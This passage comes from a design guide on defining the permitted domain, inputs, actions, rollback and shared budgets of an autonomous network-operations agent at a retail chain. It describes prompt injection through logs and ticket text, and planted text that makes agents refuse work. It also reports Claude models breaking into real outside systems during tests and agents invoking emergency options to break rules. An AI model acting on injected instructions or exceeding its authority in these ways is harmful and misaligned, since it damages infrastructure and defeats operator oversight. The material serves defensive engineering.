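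Unlike a vehicle's design domain, which describes where the system can work, an agent's domain describes where it is allowed to work. The retailer's agent might be good at repairing data-centre routers and still have no permission to touch them. Leaving the domain is also harder for a car. If snow starts to fall, a moving car still has to get somewhere safe, whereas a network agent can usually stop and call someone, unless it is halfway through a change.

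The stated domain must also match what the agent can reach. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Before the retailer tells its agent that it is working in a test lab, an engineer should try to reach a live store router from that lab and confirm that the attempt fails.

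### Duties under the EU AI Act

A retailer that trades in the EU also has to check the AI Act's meaning of "critical", which is much narrower than the retailer's own. The Act classes AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, and high-risk uses carry duties including human oversight. *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, on ai-act-law.eu, defines that infrastructure as the entries in point 8 of the annex to an EU directive on critical entities, including internet exchange points and providers of DNS, cloud and data-centre services.

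The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, interpret the category narrowly. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a system qualifies only if it is intended as a safety component, serves the management and operation of listed infrastructure, and is used by an organisation officially designated as a critical entity. A safety component must also directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and systems used only for cybersecurity do not count.

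The European Commission gives fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre as an example of a high-risk use. It excludes systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network, predict its load or help staff use a maintenance guide. None of these examples is an agent that changes routers on its own. The retailer's agent is closest to network optimisation, and a shop chain's internal network is unlikely to meet the other two conditions, so the agent is very probably not high-risk under this heading. An agent that cut the power to overheating equipment in a commercial data centre would be much closer to the fire-alarm example.

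The legal definition of a safety component has changed since the Commission published its draft. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July, explains that a system intended solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation has no safety function. But the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu also covers a component whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property, whatever its purpose. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* likewise warns that the consequences of a malfunction can be enough. This is one reason the retailer's domain excludes alarm lines and emergency phones, which in some stores may share the router with the tills.

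Article 14 of the act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the wording reproduced by activemind.legal, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's recommendations. A recital published by Mishcon de Reya adds that the system should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that it cannot override, and that overseers need the competence, training and authority for the role. For infrastructure systems, Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, so an agent with a class of pre-approved actions could comply.

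These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the July regulation postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date for this category. McCann FitzGerald note that systems already in use by then stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An operator that regularly replaces its agent's model, or expands what the agent may do, may lose that exemption.

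## Choosing the inputs the agent may rely on

Each entry in the next field, allowed inputs, needs to state what the agent may use the input for, as well as that it may read it. For example, the retailer's agent can read the comments on a fault ticket. If a store manager has written "the router needs a restart", the agent has a good reason to check the router, but it should not restart it based on the comment alone. A credential can give the agent access to the ticket system, but it cannot limit how the agent uses the comments it reads there.

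### Why the agent should read widely

A short list of sources would be easier to control but would probably make the agent's diagnoses worse. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tool-using agents often beat assistants that only retrieve documents because the agents obtain extra evidence, not because they reason better over the same inputs.

In *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis*, Roy, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on real incidents from a large IT company. The agent could search past incidents and ask questions about the incident report, but it could not query any live system. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, it found the right cause 35% of the time, against 39% for two simpler methods that drew on the same history. In 39 of its 63 wrong answers, it reported that it had too little evidence. With no extra information to draw on, the agent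 was no more accurate than the simpler methods, although it invented fewer facts. This is only indirect evidence that access to live systems would help, because the researchers tried live diagnostic tools in just one small case study.

*EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer comparison on OpenRCA, a benchmark of 335 failures in three companies' systems. The benchmark's own agent, which writes code to search the raw data, solved about 13% of cases with either of two current models. In EviRCA, conventional software first picks out the anomalies, and the model then examines them through read-only tools. This system solved 43.9% and 40.6% of cases with the same two models.

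Better evidence probably accounts for much of that gain, but the design also changed how the model worked, including how it ranked possible causes. Most of the remaining errors were due to poor judgement. In failures with a single fault, the true cause was missing from the evidence in only 22.5% of the wrong answers. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) also found cases where the agent did not follow a sound chain of evidence that existed. The retailer should therefore let its agent read widely but restrict which readings can justify a change.

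### Three classes of trust

Bilal and colleagues sort operational sources into three classes.

| Class | Examples | Use at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | Policies written as code, signed configuration baselines, inventory records with a named owner | May support a change |
| Advisory | Runbooks, tickets, reports on past incidents | May suggest a check or a repair, which the agent then verifies |
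| Untrusted | Chat logs, documents from outside, log text that users can influence | May suggest a cause to investigate |

Their rule is that untrusted material may inform a hypothesis but must not drive a change unless independent checks support it. If someone writes in the team chat that the link provider is having trouble in the north, the agent may check the northern stores, but it may not switch them to their backup links based on that message alone.

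Some sources do not fit into one class. Bilal and colleagues call telemetry "mixed" (telemetry is the measurements and records that systems produce about themselves). They list tickets as advisory in one place and as untrusted in their threat model. The retailer can avoid this by classifying fields instead of whole systems. For example, a ticket's maintenance status is authoritative because only the change system can set it, but the comment box is untrusted because anyone can type there.

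The agent may still hold back a change because of a weak source. If a comment says that a technician is replacing a cable at store 212, the agent should leave the links alone and call an engineer, even if nobody has verified the comment. A false comment leads to an unnecessary phone call, but ignoring a true one could take the tills offline. Someone could abuse this rule by planting text that makes the agent refuse to work, a threat that Bilal and colleagues also describe, so engineers should see how often the agent holds back because of comments.

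The agent's own past reports also need a class. Zhao and colleagues warn that a wrong diagnosis, once stored, can later be used as evidence for the next one. The retailer should treat each report as untrusted until an engineer has confirmed what the fault was.

### How each source goes wrong

Metrics are numbers that a system reports at regular intervals, such as the share of packets lost. Different faults can produce nearly the same numbers. Wang and colleagues give the example of network delay and packet loss, which stayed ambiguous for both of their models. So slow responses from one of the retailer's tills are not enough on their own to justify a repair.

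Traces follow a single request through every system that handles it. Operators usually keep only a sample of them, so they can miss rare faults. If the retailer keeps 1% of its traces and two payments fail in an hour (invented figures), there is a 98% chance that the sample contains neither. Losing traces matters more on some systems than on others. When Wang and colleagues removed traces, the share of correct answers fell by 45.1 percentage points on a telecoms system, 3.7 on a bank's and 0.7 on an online marketplace's. A team therefore can't copy its list of sources from another company.

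Logs are text records of events, and their wording can change with a software release. Suppose an update to the retailer's routers replaces the phrase "peer down" with "neighbour lost". A search for the old phrase would then find nothing, and the agent may conclude that the routers are healthy. Zhao and colleagues recommend storing the software version with each piece of evidence, so that a new format does not look like new behaviour.

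The retailer should keep its runbooks and record which router software each one applies to, who owns it and when someone last tried it. Zhao and colleagues report a test in which an agent that followed written procedures located 64.01% of faults, against 35.50% for an agent without them. The records matter because runbooks go stale when the systems they describe change, and Bilal and colleagues consider stale instructions potentially worse than none.

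Tickets often leave their purpose unclear. The agent cannot tell from "Please sort out 212 before opening" whether it may interrupt the store's connection. Old tickets may also help less than expected. When Roy and colleagues added engineers' discussions of past incidents to the material their agent could retrieve, its diagnoses did not clearly improve. They suspect this is partly because the discussions included the results of checks the agent had no tools to repeat.

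Even an authoritative source can mislead the agent if it is used for the wrong purpose. For example, a signed configuration baseline is the best record of how a router should be set up, but the agent needs a live reading to find out how it is set up now.

### Freshness limits

A freshness limit is the greatest age at which the agent may still use a reading to justify a change. If reading $i$ was taken at time $s_i$ and has limit $L_i$, the agent may act at time $t$ only if

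$$t - s_i \le L_i \quad \text{for every required reading } i.$$

A reading's age should be counted from when the device takes the measurement to when the agent acts on it. A dashboard that shows five-minute averages can look current while its oldest data is five minutes old. Readings can also go out of date while the agent investigates. If the agent checks the backup link at 3:00, looks into other questions and then switches the store at 3:12, it is relying on a twelve-minute-old reading. It should check the link again just before the switch.

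The limit depends on how quickly the thing can change and how much harm an outdated reading could do. A link can fail in a second, so its limit should be short. For a runbook, a version is more useful than an age, because the procedure stays valid until the router software changes. The retailer's entries might look like this (all values invented):

```yaml
inputs:
  router_readings:
    use: may support a change
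    max_age: 60 seconds
    remove_first: passwords, keys, names chosen by users
  runbooks:
    use: may suggest checks and repairs
    valid_for: router software 7.4
    owner: network team
    review_by: 2027-03-01
  ticket_comments:
    use: may suggest a cause or hold back a change
```

The `remove_first` line follows advice from Bilal and colleagues to remove secrets before the model reads the data. Filtering the agent's output is too late, since the model has already processed the secret.

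### Required evidence for a routing reset

For each action, the document also needs to list the evidence the agent must have, whatever its diagnosis. An agent can reach a correct diagnosis without good grounds for it. OpenRCA 2.0, a later version of the benchmark, also labels the steps from cause to symptom. Zhao and colleagues report that agents tested on it named the right service in 76.0% of cases, but the figure fell to 61.5% when the path to the service also had to be correct.

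One example is resetting a routing session, a connection over which two routers exchange lists of the destinations they can reach. Occasionally the session stays up while an entry in the list goes out of date, and the store's router keeps sending card payments along a path that no longer works. A reset closes and reopens the session, so the routers exchange fresh lists. During the reset, the store depends on its backup link.

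Before the agent resets the session between a store's router and the link provider, it must have all of this evidence (limits invented):

| What the agent must have seen | Source | Maximum age |
|---|---|---|
| The session is up, but test traffic over the main link does not reach either payment data centre | Two tests from the store's router, 30 seconds apart | 60 seconds |
| The store's tills have stopped checking in, while other stores' tills still do | Payment service | 2 minutes |
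| The main link is losing less than 1% of its packets | Counters on the store's router | 60 seconds |
| A test request over the backup link reached a payment data centre | Store's router and the data centre's record of the request | 60 seconds |
| The router's settings match the approved baseline | Live settings, compared with the signed copy | 5 minutes |
| Nobody has maintenance open at the store | Status field in the change system | 60 seconds |

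The first two rows establish that there is a fault. The packet-loss and baseline checks can reveal evidence against the agent's explanation. If the link is losing many packets, it is the more likely cause, and the session may not come back after a reset. If the settings differ from the baseline, someone may have made a bad edit, and a reset could apply the rest of it. Bilal and colleagues propose trying at least once to disprove the diagnosis before any change that could affect many systems. A reset affects only one store, but these checks take seconds, so there is little reason to skip them.

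### Independent sources

The retailer requires two independent sources for the claim that a store has lost its payment connection. The store's router and the payment service qualify. A software fault on the router could make its test traffic fail, but the tills would still check in with the payment service.

Other pairs only seem independent. Suppose the network team's dashboard shows store 212 as unreachable, and the payments team's alarm reports the same thing. These are separate products, but both get their data from one test machine in the first data centre. If that machine loses its own connection, both will report a fault at a store that is working normally.

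The difference is large. Let $A$ and $B$ be the events that each source wrongly reports a fault, and suppose each happens in 1% of checks (an invented figure). The chance that both are wrong is

$$P(A \cap B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A).$$

For independent sources, this is $0.01 \times 0.01$, or 1 in 10,000. If every false report comes from the shared test machine, then $P(B \mid A) = 1$ and the chance is still 1 in 100, so adding the second source doesn't reduce it. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. To find out where a pair falls, the network team should trace each reading back to the device that measured it and look for any single failure that could make both readings wrong.

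Bilal and colleagues suggest automatically comparing metrics, traces and logs, with a limit on how far they may disagree. They also note that related sensors can agree and still be wrong, so agreement is reliable only to the extent that the sources are independent. Disagreement is still a useful warning, and the job description handles it with a stop condition.

### Missing data

The document should require the agent to record a missing reading as "unknown", never as zero or healthy. A router that has stopped sending logs shows no errors, just like a router that has none. Zhao and colleagues propose a ledger that records, for each query, the hypothesis it tests, the period it covers and whether the answer was complete. With this ledger, the retailer's agent can distinguish a complete log with no errors from a log that did not arrive. If a reading on the required list is unknown, the agent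 must not carry out the action.

Missing data can count as evidence, but only when the agent knows that the source of the data is working. This is why the second row of the reset table mentions other stores. If check-ins are missing from only store 212, the store probably has a problem. If they are missing from all 400 stores, the fault could be in the payment service or its record of check-ins, and resetting 400 routing sessions would be a serious mistake.

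Some measurements are available but uninformative. Wang and colleagues describe measurements that are always near their maximum, so an alarm that triggers above a threshold can never detect a fault in them. Their system marks these measurements as blind, but it still missed many network faults on the marketplace system. In 89.6% of the network cases it got wrong there, the actual cause never appeared in the evidence.

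Missing data also makes the components that do report look worse. Zhao and colleagues recommend recording gaps explicitly so that well-instrumented components do not seem more suspicious merely because they produce more evidence. Suppose the new router at hub store 31 reports 40 measurements and the old router at a smaller store behind it reports four. Each measurement has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in any hour, independently of the others (all figures invented). The chance of at least one false alarm is

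$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 33\% \quad \text{for the new router, and} \quad 1 - 0.99^{4} \approx 4\% \quad \text{for the old one.}$$

A new router may raise more alarms than an old one because it reports more measurements. An agent that ranks suspects by their number of alarms will then keep blaming the new router, even when the old one has failed. The agent should compare each router with its own normal behaviour and list the measurements that the old router cannot provide.

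Real alarms can mislead in the same way, because the component with the strongest symptoms is often reacting to a fault elsewhere. In the single-fault cases that Wang and colleagues' system misdiagnosed, the most common error (35%) was choosing a downstream component whose readings looked more abnormal than those of the true cause.

### Instructions hidden in operational data

A language model receives its instructions and its data as text, and it can mistake part of the data for an instruction. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection. The injected text can arrive through logs as well as through more obvious routes such as tickets and chat messages. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that outsiders choose some of the text that a log records word for word, such as the names of the files they request and the way their browser identifies itself. They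 don't need a login to do this. At the retailer, a phone that joins a store's guest Wi-Fi supplies its own name, and the router may write that name into its log.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which crafted requests left misleading records in a system's telemetry, leading operations agents to compromise the clusters of machines they were managing. A defence that cleaned the telemetry according to its structure blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work. However, Bilal and colleagues name only one study that tests telemetry manipulation on operations agents, and they take most of their other evidence from general-purpose agents. Nobody has a good estimate of how often such attacks would succeed against an agent in daily use.

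The retailer can apply the same idea to its own logs. Before the agent reads a log line, ordinary software extracts the time, the device and the event code, and substitutes a neutral label for any name an outsider could have chosen. Engineers keep the full line for their investigations. The agent receives any free text it needs, such as a ticket comment, separately from its instructions and marked as data.

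Marking text as data is a weak defence on its own, and Bilal and colleagues call prompt-only defences fragile. They also want narrow tools and a gate that the model cannot bypass, so that a misled agent still cannot do much. Cleaning text doesn't help against a false number, because a compromised router can report a healthy link in a normal format. The retailer depends on its second, independent source to catch such false reports.

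## Listing the approved actions and their conditions

The approved-actions field lists what the agent may do about a fault once it has the evidence it needs. The retailer sets authority for each action separately, because any single level would be too high for some actions and too low for others. Cuneo and colleagues point out that the same language model can run a read-only assistant or an agent that changes records, so testing the model does not determine how much authority to give it. Authority also depends on the equipment. Zhao and colleagues note that a method that restarts a piece of software assumes that other copies can replace it, but Store 212 has only one router, and restarting it takes the whole store offline.

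The retailer uses four levels of authority. The agent may read, propose a change for an engineer to carry out, execute a change once an engineer has approved that particular one, or execute alone. The level depends on the target as well as the action (all entries invented):

| Action | Ordinary store | Hub store | Data-centre router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read counters, routes and settings | Read | Read | Read |
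| Ask the provider's router to resend its routes | Execute alone | Propose | None |
| Reset the session with the provider | Execute alone | Propose | None |
| Switch to the backup link | Execute alone | Propose | None |
| Restart the router | Execute with approval | Propose | None |

### Standard changes as a precedent

IT departments already approve some changes in advance. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university's guide for its staff, describes a standard change as a low-risk, routine change that follows a documented procedure and needs no new assessment each time. Staff assess normal changes in proportion to their risk, and handle emergency changes faster, with a full review afterwards. ServiceNow's *Change types*, the documentation for a widely used change-management product, adds that a standard change must be frequent and have repeatable steps and a proven history of success.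 Under UCF IT's *Change Management Policy Procedure* (2017), from the University of Central Florida, the change advisory board reviews and pre-approves standard changes, so it reviews each type of change once instead of reviewing every instance.

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, has a similar rule. Its *Significant Change Notification* (2026) exempts "routine recurring" changes from formal notice and notes that they often run without human intervention. To qualify, a change must be part of normal duties, have no major effect on availability and need no executive approval. Providers must give 30 business days' notice of "transformative" changes, such as replacing a critical outside supplier.

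The precedent doesn't fully cover an agent, because an agent also decides when to use the procedure. If the retailer's engineers have reset 200 store sessions without trouble (an invented figure), that is good evidence that the procedure works, but much weaker evidence that an agent will choose the right stores and times, since engineers chose them in all 200 cases. A change that is routine for engineers may therefore be unsuitable for an agent. FedRAMP lists firewall rule updates as routine, but Smith and Pai would forbid an agent to change access control lists, which do much the same job on a router.

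The retailer gives its agent no emergency category. The agents that Lee and colleagues tested often broke rules by using an emergency option, and an agent that can declare an emergency can approve its own exceptions.

### The registry and the allow list

In Smith and Pai's draft, developers write the action registry, a fixed catalogue of what the agent can do. Each entry specifies the action's parameters, risk level and reversibility. The operator chooses which of these actions go on the allow list. If the model suggests an action that isn't in the registry, the agent discards it. To add a new type of action, a developer must build it and an operator must approve it.

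Keeping the list of approved actions separate from the registry protects the retailer when its supplier updates the agent. Suppose an update expands the registry from 30 actions to 34. The agent is not allowed to use the four new actions until the retailer approves them. If the retailer had approved "everything in the registry", the supplier would have extended the agent's authority without asking anyone.

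The draft also has a general ceiling on risk. Actions that leave no lasting effect are low risk, recoverable interruptions are medium, and major disruptions or permanent changes are high. By default, the agent may take low- and medium-risk actions alone but needs approval for high-risk ones. The ceiling is a useful backstop but too coarse to replace a level for each action. Smith and Pai rate a change to a routing metric, which makes a router prefer one path over another, as high risk. If the retailer's link switch works this way, the agent would need a ceiling of "high" to do it alone, and that ceiling would also let it restart routers alone.

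Ten prohibitions apply even if an operator wants to override them. Several protect engineers' access and the agent's own rules. The others forbid the agent to:

- delete any section of a router's configuration;
- change routing policy, or the numbers that identify networks to one another;
- shut down all of a router's interfaces at once;
- run arbitrary commands;
- send configurations, credentials or network maps to unapproved outside services;
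- work without a functioning audit trail.

When several actions could fix a fault, Smith and Pai want the agent to prefer the least disruptive. Their order is:

1. Raise an alert and change nothing.
2. Clear counters or statistics.
3. Make a soft reset, which asks a neighbouring router to resend its routes while the session stays up.
4. Make a hard reset, which closes the session and reopens it.
5. Turn an interface off or on.
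6. Change a routing metric.

For a store with an out-of-date route, the agent should therefore try a soft reset before a hard one. This order is a sensible default, but it ranks actions by type and ignores circumstances. For example, turning off an unused interface disturbs nobody, but it ranks as more disruptive than resetting the session that carries a store's card payments.

Each action may also have only one target, such as one interface or one session, and the agent must reject "all" as a target. This limits the blast radius, meaning the systems and users an action could harm, and makes the result easier to check and undo. The rule works less well when many users share one target, which is why the retailer's agent may propose changes to hub routers but not make them.

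Finally, Smith and Pai prohibit repairs in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Their example is moving traffic off an interface, changing the interface and moving the traffic back. An engineer at the retailer might well do this for store 212, but an agent that fails halfway leaves the store in a state nobody planned for. The prohibition doesn't cover trying a soft reset and then a hard one, because the agent can safely stop after either.

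### One entry in full

An entry needs ten parts. This one covers the reset of a single store's session with its link provider (all values invented):

| Part | What it settles | Entry for the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The one operation covered | `reset_provider_session` |
| Permitted target | What the agent may change | The provider session on one router in `store-routers-v14` |
| Parameter limits | The values the agent may fill in | One store number; no lists, ranges or "all" |
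| Preconditions | What must be true just before the action | Every reading on the evidence list for a reset, taken after a soft reset that did not help |
| Recorded prior state | What the agent saves first | Session status, routes received, the path card payments now take, link preference |
| Expected result | The readings that count as success | Session up; test traffic over the main link reaches a payment data centre; tills checking in |
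| Time to verify | How long the agent waits and watches | All three within 90 seconds, then steady until 10 minutes after the reset |
| Rollback | What happens if the result does not appear | No undo exists for the reset; keep the store on its backup link and call the network engineer on duty |
| Rate limit | How often the action may run | Once per store in 24 hours; one store at a time across all agents |
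| Authority level | Who decides | Execute alone |

Much of this is ordinary change planning. The University of North Carolina's *Information Technology Change Management Standard* requires a plan for undoing each change and a list of "rollback triggers", the signs that the change will not succeed. In the retailer's entry, the trigger is that an expected reading is missing when the time runs out, even if the reset seems to have nearly worked.

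Smith and Pai would cancel the action if the agent cannot record the prior state. They also require the agent to take new readings afterwards and to ignore any timer that suppresses repeated alerts. By default, their agent waits 300 seconds before repeating an alert, so if it checked for alerts two minutes after a failed reset, it would find none and could conclude that the store was fixed.

### Actions that only look reversible

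Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' tool calls into five classes according to how well someone could undo them. Exact restoration has three requirements. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent must already be able to write it back without another person's help. And no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. Several common operations look reversible but do not meet all three:

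- A reset drops a session, and the router soon opens a new one. A card payment that was halfway through does not resume, and the customer may have left.
- Deleted data is gone unless a copy exists somewhere the deletion did not reach, as PocketOS found. Even clearing a counter, which Smith and Pai rate as low risk, erases a running total that could show an engineer when a link began to fail. The agent can save a copy of the total, but it usually can't put the number back into the router.
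- A bad route can cut the agent off from the router it has just changed. The saved settings may be perfect, but the command to restore them cannot arrive. The router therefore needs an automatic undo, set before the change, like the one for a link switch.
- A message to the link provider may send a technician to the store. *Task-State Governance* calls such actions "compensatable", because *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a cancellation message as a way to counterbalance the first message, not to erase it.

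Undoing a change can also destroy someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi edited test files, sometimes let a second writer make further changes, and then tried different ways of undoing the first edit. Restoring a snapshot of the whole file brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work. Merging the versions preserved that work if the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row someone had since added to it. The database then matched its original state, so a check against that state would have passed.

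The same thing could happen at store 212 if an engineer adds a temporary route after the agent's change and the agent then restores the router's full configuration. A safer rollback restores only the setting the agent changed, and only if that setting still has the value the agent gave it. Otherwise, the agent should leave the router alone and call the engineer.

People find reversibility hard to judge. One of the paper's two authors reviewed 148 ratings from the project's draft registry, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI model, and agreed with only 75. For 67 of the other 73, the reviewer judged the action harder to undo than the draft rating indicated. The review was not independent, and the reviewer made some mistakes too, but the result suggests that the retailer should try each rollback on a spare router before trusting its rating.

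Smith and Pai allow an irreversible action only for faults of the highest severity, and by default only once per target in 24 hours. They describe a session reset as recoverable but do not say whether it counts as reversible. Since a reset cannot restore the payments it interrupts, the retailer applies the limit for irreversible actions. The harm is usually small because the preconditions require the store's tills to have already stopped checking in.

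### Repeating an action safely

Suppose the agent sends the reset for store 212 and the reply gets lost. The agent cannot tell whether the router received the command. If it sends the command again, it may drop a session that was just recovering.

An action is safe to repeat if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Engineers call this property idempotence, and *Revisable by Design* (2026) writes it as

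$$\text{exec}(a) \circ \text{exec}(a) \equiv \text{exec}(a),$$

where $\text{exec}(a)$ is the effect of carrying out action $a$. The paper applies the term only to actions that change nothing outside the agent, but the equation also fits some that do. "Put store 212 on its backup link" is safe to repeat. "Switch store 212 to its other link" is not, because a second call moves the store back to the faulty link. Smith and Pai's draft has this weakness where it lets an agent "toggle" an interface to the opposite of its current state. Naming the desired state in the command avoids the problem.

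Every reset drops the session again, and no wording can make it idempotent, so the retailer's tool derives a number from the fault ticket and stores it with the result. A second request with the same number returns the stored result without resetting the router again. The tool has to keep this record because the agent's software may crash and restart from a state saved before the reset, leaving the agent with no record of having sent it. Similarly, Smith and Pai count actions from the audit trail so that a restart does not set the agent's rate-limit counts back to zero.

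### STRATUS and transactional non-regression

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. One of the most developed examples is STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud systems without human help (Chen, Pan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025). It divides the work among four agents. Two detect and diagnose faults with read-only access, one makes repairs, and one undoes them.

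They call their safety property transactional non-regression. It depends on a severity score for the system's state $s$:

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|.$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of active alerts, $|V|$ the number of breached service targets and $|L|$ the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights $w$ are positive. A total crash has infinite severity. Each repair is a transaction:

1. The repair agent records the current state.
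2. It runs a sequence of up to 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity again. If the score is no higher than before, the change stays. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

It follows that after every transaction

$$\mu(s) \le \mu(s_0),$$

where $s_0$ is the state in which STRATUS found the system. The proof is by induction, since each transaction either leaves the score no higher or puts the earlier state back. In one of the paper's examples, the agent installs a faulty version of some software, and severity climbs from 15 to 24 and then 30. The undo agent brings it back to 15.

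The guarantee covers only what the other agents see between transactions. Customers use the system during transactions too, and in this example they get the service at severity 30. The severity score can also fall when a repair does more harm than good. If every weight is 1, a repair that clears three minor alerts but breaches two payment targets lowers the severity by one, so the change stays.

Chen and colleagues need three assumptions for the proof, and each of them is demanding on a real network.

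Only one agent may change the system at a time. STRATUS enforces this with a lock, but the lock applies only to its own agents. At the retailer, an engineer or the network controller could change a router during a transaction, and undoing the transaction might then erase that change.

Undoing an action must restore the recorded state exactly. STRATUS rejects any action that has no undo, and it replaces some deletions with moves to a backup volume. It saves the state of each resource before changing it, then undoes changes by restoring the saved states in reverse order. This suits Kubernetes, the cloud platform where the researchers tested it, because Kubernetes continually adjusts running software to match a written description, so restoring the old description restores most of the system. The researchers acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when applications hold their own data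 or interact with the outside world, and both conditions apply to a store router handling card payments.

The number of commands in a transaction must have a limit, which the paper calls a bounded risk window. The researchers chose a limit of 20 because success rates levelled off after about 15 steps, so it reflects performance more than danger. The limit does not prevent a single command from doing a great deal of harm.

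The tests used two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which inject faults into emulated cloud systems. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, STRATUS repaired 69.2% of the faults in AIOpsLab and 50.0% in ITBench. The next best agents managed 46.2% and 9.2%. The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab faults repaired (of 13) | ITBench faults repaired (of 18) |
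|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9 | 9 |
| Retries without undoing the failed attempt | 3 | 9 |
| No retries | 2 | 2 |

The AIOpsLab results support the case for undo. When a first repair failed and stayed in place, later attempts almost never worked. On ITBench, undo made no difference. The researchers explain that in eight of the 18 problems, the injected fault disappeared when the affected software restarted, so STRATUS could succeed by restarting things one by one. They warn that restarting may not fix real faults that persist, such as a misconfiguration.

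GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably get more repairs right the first time. Retries would then matter less, but failed repairs would still need to be undone. The evidence for STRATUS is also still experimental. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, grades it as benchmark-level, below the evidence for systems that operators have reported using in production.

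STRATUS retries too often for a store network. It allows nine retries, and it made at least five in over 30% of the AIOpsLab repair problems. Suppose each link switch interrupts store 212 for 40 seconds and switching back interrupts it for another 40. Nine failed attempts would then interrupt the store for 12 minutes, more than half its monthly error budget of 22 minutes. Smith and Pai set a default of three retries per fault and a maximum of five.

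They also define success more strictly than STRATUS, which keeps a change that leaves the severity unchanged. Their agent must undo any change that does not improve matters. The retailer should follow the stricter rule wherever a change can be undone, because useless changes accumulate and the engineer who takes over has to work out which ones matter.

*POLAR* (2026), which proposes a different safeguard for agents' tool calls, raises a further objection. STRATUS builds its undo sequence from the commands it has already run, so nobody can inspect that sequence before the commands run. The retailer's entry avoids this problem because the approvers read the fallback before the agent uses the action.

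### When permitted actions add up to harm

An approved action can be safe on its own and still contribute to an outage when many copies of the agent take it at once. Suppose the retailer runs a separate copy for each fault. One night the link provider makes a routing mistake that leaves 60 northern stores with an out-of-date route. Each copy finds that its own store meets the conditions for a reset, so the rules allow it to start one. The 60 resets start within a minute of one another and push the stores onto backup links that share one mobile network, which cannot carry them all (invented figures).

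Per-agent rate limits don't prevent this. Smith and Pai set a "global" default of five repairs an hour, which an operator may raise to 20. But they confine each agent to its own device or those assigned to it, so the limit covers only that agent's repairs. With one agent on each of the retailer's 397 ordinary store routers, the default would allow a total of 1,985 repairs an hour.

*Global Coherence* (2026) gives an example in which two agents share a budget of 10 and each checks only its own spending. Each may validly spend 6, for a total of 12. Checking more carefully cannot help, because neither agent sees the total. The paper suggests either having the agents check a shared ledger before they spend or giving each a fixed share of the budget. Fixed shares are simpler, but one agent cannot use what the other has left over.

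*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) uses a simulation to show how the problem grows with the number of agents. It modelled 50 purchasing agents, each with a limit of $50,000 per order, at a company willing to risk $250,000 in a day. When a price alert gave all the agents a reason to buy at once, every order was within its agent's limit, but the company exceeded its own limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With ten agents, the company stayed within its limit, and with 1,000 it exceeded the limit by a factor of 48.

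A shared ledger kept every run within the limit. Before an agent acts, the ledger reserves the cost $c$ of the action, and it refuses unless

$$\text{reserved} + \text{committed} + c \le B,$$

where $B$ is the shared budget. The check has to come before the action. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once losses reach the limit. It overshot slightly when it saw losses instantly, and reached 2.2 times the limit when its information arrived late. The ledger has a price too, since it let through only 14% of the orders in the rush.

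The retailer can base its budget on the ratings it has already agreed. These let the agent propose, but not make, changes that could stop card payments in two or more stores, so all the copies together may put only one store at risk at a time. The ledger reserves the one available slot when a reset, link switch or other interruption begins, and frees it when the ten-minute check succeeds or an engineer takes over the store. That allows about six resets an hour, which is plenty for scattered faults. It is far too few for a fault in 60 stores, but that needs an engineer and a call to the provider anyway.

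Mohammadi and Bindschaedler guarantee that the costs declared in the ledger stay within budget, but real losses can still exceed the budget if a declared cost is wrong or several losses share a cause. For example, if the retailer's ledger counts every router as one store, the declared cost for the router at store 118 is too low, because that router also serves four temporary Christmas shops.

*Global Coherence* recommends naming an owner for every limit that spans several agents. At the retailer, that owner is the head of network operations, because no single copy of the agent and no engineer watching one store can see the total. Smith and Pai would treat any limit the agent cannot look up as already reached, so when the ledger is down, the retailer's agents change nothing and the engineer on duty handles the faults.

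## Writing stop conditions for ambiguous evidence

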